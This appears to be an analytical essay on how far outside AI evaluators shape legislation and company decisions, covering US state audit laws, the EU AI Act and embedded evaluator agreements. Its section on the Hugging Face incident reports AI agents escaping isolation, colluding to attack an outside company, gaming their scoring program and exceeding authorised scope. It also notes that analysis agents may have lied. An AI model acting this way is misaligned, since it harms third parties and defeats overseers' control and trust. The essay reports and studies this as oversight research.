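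- Contractors lost the protection for whistleblowers. The committee noted that this leaves out auditors and red-teamers, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally became confidential summaries for a state agency.

The second of these may matter as much as the loss of the audits. Evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements most need legal protection when they find something alarming that the developer doesn't want the government to know about.

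The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that OpenAI had complained about regulation stifling innovation. Meta had also launched a political fund to discourage regulation, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed another. This all came before the amendments, so industry pressure is the most likely explanation for them. But the committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change, and it isn't clear whose pressure counted most.

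Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the audit requirement was removed. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill and said it had worked with Wiener on it. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the requirement removed, and the company later supported one in Illinois.

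### New York and two other Californian bills

New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the legislature first passed the act with the requirement, which was removed during "months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". The paper doesn't name the companies involved.

It is not certain when New York's bill lost its audit requirement. The California committee's July analysis also said that the version awaiting the governor's signature required audits, but its footnote leads to an earlier draft. By September the committee had removed this point from its comparison of the two bills. New York's legislators may therefore have dropped the audits before they voted, rather than in later negotiations with the governor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes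 that neither California's nor New York's enacted law requires audits of developers' compliance.

Two other Californian bills dealt with who would do the checking. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state license private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, which would have helped answer the complaint that nobody knows who is qualified. The California committee named AB 1405 among the bills that had faced the same concern about an immature market.

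### What Illinois auditors will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from 1 January 2028, two years before California's audits would have begun. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

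The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has fallen short and how well its internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

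The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and may ban the auditor from taking notes or make the auditor work on company premises.

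An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework but doesn't have to test the model, so a developer with a low standard could pass every year. NYU Stern's centre considers this modest requirement sensible as long as experts disagree about safety benchmarks, but warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The audits could make this worse, since the easiest way to pass is to promise very little. They would work better if the state also set a minimum standard for the frameworks.

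Developers can satisfy the law by following a federal standard only if that standard includes equivalent audits, which gives the law a strong defence against a weaker federal rule. The auditors that companies promised in the voluntary White House Accord would not obviously meet this condition. Congress could still override the state law, and Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement makes it more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws.

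### External testing and the EU's alerts

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what METR and UK AISI do. Developers who sign it are supposed to test their models for systemic risks and have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The exception for not finding evaluators is reasonable while there are so few of them, but it weakens a developer's incentive to help the field grow.

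The AI Act also gives independent experts a formal way to raise an alarm. They belong to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, and the procedure has several steps:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk. It can ask the Commission to get information from the developer.
2. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its facts and reasons.
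3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to investigate.
4. If it investigates, it must consult the Board before evaluating the model.
5. It can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.
6. If this isn't enough, it can use its powers to order changes, up to a recall, and fine a developer that refuses.

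The panel can also issue an alert to draw attention to a model below the EU's training-compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

The Commission has had its full powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert or the Commission has made an enforcement decision since then. A fine in the first few months would be surprising, because the Commission must first collect evidence and hear from the developer.

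On paper, the EU AI Act gives evaluators more influence than any of the American laws. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This requirement is about as close as a law can get to guaranteeing instrumental influence. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate every alert from the scientific panel. If the Commission holds back because it is worried about trade relations with the United States, or about driving AI companies away, the panel can do little more than send another alert.

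### Did industry decide which proposals passed?

A sceptic could explain most of the American results by what the affected companies would accept, without mentioning evaluators. Legislators required thresholds, which the leading developers already used. California removed audits when industry objected, while Illinois kept them after Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The Californian case supports this, since expert advice was not decisive there. The governor's own experts had argued for outside assessment and the committee agreed, but the audits were dropped over the summer.

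In Illinois, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards. Similar doubts were raised in California, but this time the audit provision passed. The obvious difference is that two of the largest developers now supported the audits. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports that legislators negotiated amendments with Anthropic, among others, including a delay from 2027 to 2028. The Senate then passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

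Two states are not enough to prove the sceptic right. Illinois acted almost a year later, when models were more capable and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 had just put AI security in the news. Its legislators could also point to the laws in California and New York and present audits as the next step. Industry also did not get everything it wanted in California, where trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before a fine and SB 53 passed without this.

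Industry support is also compatible with evaluators' influence, because evaluators may have helped to produce it. Anthropic backed SB 53, which was based on a practice that the company had adopted partly because of METR. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support it, since rivals that spent less on safety could undercut the company. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for creating "a level playing field". If METR had sent its proposal only to legislators in 2023, the companies might well have fought it. By persuading one developer first, METR gained an ally with money, lobbyists and an interest in binding its competitors.

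But the companies also decided which parts of the idea to adopt. They were already documenting thresholds routinely when California began requiring it. A compulsory pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, and no American state has imposed one through these laws. Evaluators can make more progress with a costly proposal if governments will act without the developers' consent, but they would then need evidence strong enough to outweigh the developers' objections.

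## Do AI companies change course because of outside evaluators?

AI companies fix flaws that outside evaluators find, and sometimes release more information because evaluators ask for it. There is much less evidence that an evaluator has made a company delay a model or stop training one.

Company decisions are not public policy, but they may be the only decisions an evaluator's findings can change when testing is voluntary and no official has to act on the results.

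### Repairs after outside tests

The best-documented repairs are small. In March 2026, METR (2026) described an exercise that tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since patched some of them. Because the vulnerabilities were new, Anthropic probably would not have fixed them then without the exercise. But outsiders can't tell which flaws remain, because METR announced the repairs in a single sentence and the full 26-page report went to Anthropic. Even within METR, only some staff saw a redacted version.

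In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. According to an anonymous US official, CAISI and the NSA demanded extra work on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is a weaker example of voluntary change, because Anthropic needed the government's consent to put the model back on sale.

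The system cards that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities show that the developers knew about the flaws, but readers also need to know what the developers did about them and whether UK AISI tested the result.

METR came closer to this with gpt-oss, two models OpenAI released for anyone to download. It reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing how dangerous the models could be, and published a summary of its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up. If evaluators did this routinely, it would be much easier to tell how often companies take their advice.

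Evaluators can also easily get too much credit. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and issued a second review dated 3 March. METR's comments may have improved the later version of the report, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

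OpenAI had started the agents separately and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these later joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described "thousands" of agents collaborating, more than METR counted. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

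The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of 29 July, but spent six days there over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample could easily miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

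The number of agents is more reliable than the explanation of their motives. To check the data, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were too long for a person to read in the time available, so the researchers left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. They sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

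OpenAI also decided what the team could investigate. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done but could not assess whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the broad terms of the investigation. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and made METR paraphrase others. METR stated that the public report noted any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

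METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the transcripts would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Which came first, the pauses or the report?

OpenAI paused some of its work several times that summer and autumn. METR's report was published after the August pauses, so its publication could not have caused them.

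| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the attack |
| 29 July | The outside researchers begin work at OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces a pause in internal work on GPT-6 Astra that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report |
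| 28 August | OpenAI starts the run it had kept on hold |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets around an internet restriction |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training and testing of its most capable models when they use tools |

METR's researchers privately gave OpenAI one report before they returned on 5 August and a second before 15 August. OpenAI could have read both before it disclosed the training pause on 18 August, so the private findings could have influenced the company.

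It is not very likely, though. OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and was running its own, larger investigation. It didn't need METR's count of 700 agents to see that something had gone badly wrong. On 7 August it also gave a separate reason for caution, saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

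The September pause came after METR's report, but OpenAI attributed it to the incident on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Neither explanation depends on METR. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to press reports, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests.

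METR had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI gave the researchers more access because they pointed out gaps in the data, and it drew partly on their work for its own report. Without them, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's description of an attack by its own agents.

### Did the report prompt official inquiries?

In September, after METR published its report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, so the report could have influenced him. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, and OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR, so he could have opened the inquiry without knowing about METR's work. If Hawley asked about something that only METR had found, that would be better evidence of METR's influence than the timing.

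According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so METR's report can't have prompted it. The commission's staff may still have used the report when deciding what to ask, but there is no public evidence that they did.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. In August, METR had the transcripts and interviewed staff, but most questions about training were out of scope.

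### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for embedded evaluators. About 95% of the agents involved were running a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so pre-deployment testing of its products would have missed that model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls a model, which testers can't learn from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

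Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms can differ a lot, as they do between the agreements with METR and Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space, and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, with staff to explain them |
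| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share most information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

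Anthropic's staff may not give METR customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic's models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic can also redact such information from what METR publishes. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

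Infobae describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic, with METR alone getting the best terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing their findings.

Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the firms they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture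 is much bigger than any nonprofit evaluator and could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it would still have a reason not to annoy a business partner.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The other two organisations are Transluce, another evaluator, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

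Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right, because an employee can follow a problem from one project to another, while Apollo will see material that OpenAI has selected. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's promise. It also called them a first phase, so it may widen access later.

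The rule about conversations with staff could also matter a lot. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds separate proof or OpenAI confirms it. However, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

Staff also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

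### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR published two reviews of Anthropic on 5 November that show what an evaluator can do with deep access. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said work on the reviews began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

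The results were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious reason to want a more favorable report.

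METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

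That is a reasonable argument, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But it means a legislator who wants to act on METR's estimate has to take most of it on trust. One solution would be to let a government institute such as UK AISI read the unredacted version and say whether it agrees.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will change anything as a result. McCandlish promised a report on the pace of AI progress inside the company, along with new safety and security measures. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR and Anthropic still disagreed about part of this subject in November.

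### Permission and promises

The companies can still restrict or end all these arrangements, as AP pointed out, and METR's record shows how much it needs their cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models from March 2023 to September 2026, all done in partnership with the developers. It lists three assessments done without company involvement, all of DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download.

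METR refuses payment, discloses when a company has redacted its work, and explains whether the missing material mattered. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that METR isn't hiding an unfavourable conclusion to keep a client. These safeguards can't make a company renew its agreement with METR, but they make ending it more embarrassing, since METR could say publicly that it had lost access.

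Companies can also withdraw their own promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which METR's ideas had inspired, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic removed this unconditional pledge. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might let a less careful one overtake it. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition, so the pledge no longer applies in the situation where it would have mattered most.

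Embedded evaluators could face the same problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. An evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI may learn about a dangerous model months earlier than an outsider would, but the company still decides whether to stop training it.

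## How often do officials follow expert advice?

US cities later used 27% of the measures they had tested in their own trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, acts in line with its expert committees 88% of the time. Neither figure measures influence, because officials often have their own reasons for doing what advisers suggest. A randomised experiment can measure influence, and one in Brazil found that hearing about research on a policy made mayors about 10 percentage points more likely to use it.

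### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention in late 2016. The researchers picked 881 of them at random and invited them to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such letters.

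Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. They may have been keener on collecting taxes, so comparing them with the other mayors would be misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then divided the difference by 0.379 to account for the invited mayors who didn't attend. A difference of about 4 points, for example, implies an effect of just over 10 points on the mayors who attended.

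The session's estimated effect on the use of reminders was 10.3 percentage points. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of municipalities used them. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. The session probably worked, but its effect could have been small.

Although the session increased the use of reminder letters, crediting the research whenever a mayor attended and later sent letters would be wrong about three times out of four. This estimate assumes that, without the session, the mayors who attended would have used reminders at the same rate as the uninvited group. On that assumption, about 42% of them used reminders afterwards, and only a quarter of those did so because of the session.

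The policy was also easy to promote, because letters are cheap and uncontroversial and a trusted association of municipalities ran the convention. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that recommending the letters without presenting any research would have worked just as well. But the session had a lasting effect on beliefs. More than a year later, estimates of how well the letters worked were closer to the research findings in municipalities whose mayors had attended, even among tax officials who had not been there.

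### How officials revise their beliefs

In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. After seeing a study's result, the officials moved their guesses about a third of the way towards it on average. Around a quarter did not change their guess.

How far they should have moved depends on how certain they were and how precise the study was. If an official expects an effect of $\mu_0$ with variance $v_0$, and a study finds an effect of $Y$ with variance $v_1$, Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate of

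$$\mu_1=\mu_0+k(Y-\mu_0),\qquad k=\frac{v_0}{v_0+v_1}$$

when both uncertainties follow a bell curve. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's variance is also 1, then $k$ is 0.5 and the official should now expect 4 points. If the study is much less precise, with a variance of 4, $k$ is 0.2 and the new estimate should be only 3.4.

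In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how people change their expectations of a programme after seeing new results. They recruited 400 people, mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers made up 21%, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies. Each person gave the range of effects they expected a programme to have, then saw invented results. These were randomly better or worse than expected, and came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

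People changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect reasoner would, with a margin of error 31% too narrow. Researchers were not noticeably less biased than policymakers, but policymakers started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

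For AI evaluators, neglect of uncertainty is the more worrying of the two biases. For example, an official who ignores the wide interval around METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 will treat a rough estimate as fact. Evaluators may be able to reduce the problem by changing how they present results, since people in the experiment responded better to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals.

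A bias towards good news could also make officials underreact to warnings about a dangerous model. That is more speculative, because Hjort and colleagues found no such bias in Brazil, and both experiments were about social programmes.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined whether 30 US cities adopted measures they had tested in 73 randomised trials. The cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve government services. Most trials tested a new or reworded letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. The researchers counted a measure as adopted if the city department had since used at least one of the versions it had tested.

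Cities adopted 20 of the 73 measures tested, and the results of the trials seemed to make little difference. According to a later summary by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), cities adopted 10 of the 33 measures that had clearly worked (30%) and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or a negative one (25%). Experts had predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the successful measures.

Evidence may still matter. There were so few trials that the 95% confidence interval for that 5-point difference runs from about −21 to +32. Cities also adopted 38% of the measures in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, a gap that could be real or due to chance.

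It mattered much more whether the city was already sending something similar. When a trial changed an existing letter, the city kept the change in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial introduced a new letter, the city kept it in only 6 of 52, because nobody had the job of sending it again. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. City employees said that having leaders make adoption a priority would help most, and that stronger evidence and simple reminders would help least.

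None of these studies involved AI or national legislators, who have more advisers and face more lobbying than a city's parking department. But the trials' results should have been easy to adopt, because the cities had helped design the trials, the measures were cheap, and officials had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand. Most AI evaluations have none of these advantages.

### Acceptance rates for formal advice

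The figures for official advisers are much higher. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the votes of the FDA's drug committees with the agency's later decisions. These committees consist mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, and the FDA doesn't have to follow their votes. Older studies cited in the paper found less agreement, with rates of 78% for 2008 to 2015 and 72% for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

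The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate anyone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The rates in the table for these two bodies are approximate and come from their own counts.

| Adviser | Cases | What counts as accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | 298 votes, 2010–2021 | The FDA's action matched the majority vote by November 2022 | 88% |
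| NTSB | Roughly 15,000 recommendations since 1967 | The board judges that the recipient has done enough | Over 80% |
| GAO | Recommendations made four years earlier | The GAO judges that the agency has carried them out | About 75% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. A committee votes on a question the FDA chose, while the NTSB and the GAO write their own recommendations and decide when a recipient has met them. An adviser can also raise its acceptance rate by asking only for things it expects to get.

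The date of the count matters too. A year after the vote, the FDA had rejected or not yet approved 88% of the new drugs that its advisers opposed. By November 2022, that share had fallen to 67% because the agency had since approved some of the drugs, often years after the vote.

### Agreement without influence

Two bodies that never communicate will still agree fairly often. If an agency approves a share $p$ of products and a committee independently favours a share $q$, they agree with probability

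$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

If an adviser recommends approval in 80% of cases and an agency independently approves 80%, the two would agree about 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An adviser with no influence could therefore claim that the agency follows its advice about two-thirds of the time.

For new drugs, the FDA's committees voted in favour in 149 of 215 cases (69%), and the agency approved 135 of the 215 within a year (63%). Chance would produce agreement in

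$$0.69\times0.63+0.31\times0.37\approx0.55$$

or 55% of cases. The real figure after a year was 86%, so chance can't explain it.

Influence isn't the only other explanation, though, because the committee and the agency look at the same clinical trials. Imagine that every drug is either clearly good enough or clearly not, and that the committee and the FDA each judge it correctly 93% of the time without consulting each other. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is

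$$0.93^2+0.07^2\approx0.87$$

That almost exactly matches the FDA's record, with no influence in either direction. AI evaluators and ministers are in a similar position, since a model that alarms one will often alarm the other.

Daval and colleagues write that the FDA may agree with its advisers because they persuade it. But the advisers may also be good at predicting what the agency was going to do, or the agency may organise a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

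### When the agency has already taken a view

A committee can change a decision only if the agency was leaning the other way, so the most informative cases are those where the agency's earlier position is known. But the FDA's reviewers may still be undecided when the committee votes, because the FDA may convene a committee when questions arise about a product's safety or the data submitted to support it, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*.

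Suppose the committee votes on 100 drugs. On 80 of them it votes the way the reviewers were already leaning, and the FDA follows all 80 votes. On the other 20 it disagrees with the reviewers, and the FDA follows five of its votes. The FDA has followed the committee 85% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time when the committee disagreed with the reviewers. In some of those five cases, the agency might have changed its mind anyway after a closer look at the data.

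Lavertu and Weimer (2011) pointed out in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* that there was little systematic research on how committees' advice influences the executive branch. The overall rates at which officials follow expert advice do not show how that advice influences them.

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab even though an advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it in November 2020. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that after the vote, FDA reviewers made an extensive effort to counter the committee's criticisms. The committee's opposition made the approval much more embarrassing. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reports that the FDA also approved the cancer drug selinexor after its advisers had voted 8 to 5 against accelerated approval.

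Some evidence suggests that the committees influence the FDA. For six drugs, a committee voted no at one meeting and yes at a later one, and the FDA approved all six after the second vote. This comparison holds the drug constant, so it is better evidence than a rate of agreement. But companies often have more data by a second meeting, and those data could have persuaded the committee and the agency separately.

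An agency can also limit its advisers' influence by consulting them less. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite. So the FDA still followed the committees' advice at a high rate, but it stopped asking for that advice on most new drugs. Worst Pills, Best Pills counted 38 meetings across all FDA committees in 2024 and 11 from January to early November 2025.

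### Does a duty to respond help?

Under federal law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An agency that receives recommendations from the GAO must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about them. Officials accept a high share of both bodies' recommendations, but that alone does not show that the duty to respond is the reason.

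The rates alone can't show that a legal duty to respond makes officials more likely to follow advice. The rate is even higher for the FDA's committees, though the agency is free to reject their advice. The NTSB and the GAO also have advantages besides the duty, such as long experience and, in the NTSB's case, the public attention that follows a crash. A better test would compare similar recommendations to recipients with and without a duty to respond. The NTSB also makes recommendations to companies and state governments, which have no such duty, but they differ from a federal department in many other ways.

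There is still a good argument for the duty to reply. City employees surveyed about the trials wanted their leaders to make adoption a priority, and a minister who has to sign a reply must at least decide what to do. But the employees also thought simple reminders wouldn't help much, so the duty may achieve very little if a junior official can meet it with a form letter.

A public reply also makes influence easier to measure. If a department rejects a recommendation in April but adopts it in September, its earlier position is on record. Even the FDA could improve how it replies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* proposes formal guidance on how the agency should notify a committee when it decides against the committee's vote.

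### Where the AI institutes stand

Officials usually have no pending decision that the institutes' findings could inform. When FDA advisers vote on a new drug, the agency has an application to decide, but neither Britain nor the United States requires approval for a new AI model. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, for example, were available to anyone but were not tied to a pending decision. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was an exception, because the US government had to decide whether to lift its export controls and could use CAISI's reported verdict on Anthropic's fixes.

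Evaluators sometimes address their findings to a specific recipient. UK AISI's directors addressed their November letter to the Prime Minister, and evaluators report security flaws to the company that built the model. But if a letter describes a danger without recommending anything, its recipient has nothing specific to accept or refuse, and researchers can't calculate an acceptance rate.

Ministers have no duty to respond to UK AISI, and US federal officials have no duty to respond to CAISI. The EU comes closest to such a duty, because the Commission must decide whether to investigate an alert from its scientific panel. British evaluators can get a response indirectly if MPs repeat their findings in a select committee report, since the government is expected to reply to those reports.

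Companies can often act on advice easily, as OpenAI did when it quickly fixed problems in ChatGPT Agent. Acting on advice tends to be harder for governments. A new regulator, for example, needs a law, money and staff, and developers may oppose it. The experience of the US cities suggests that officials would more readily add a test to something they already do, such as checking software before they buy it.

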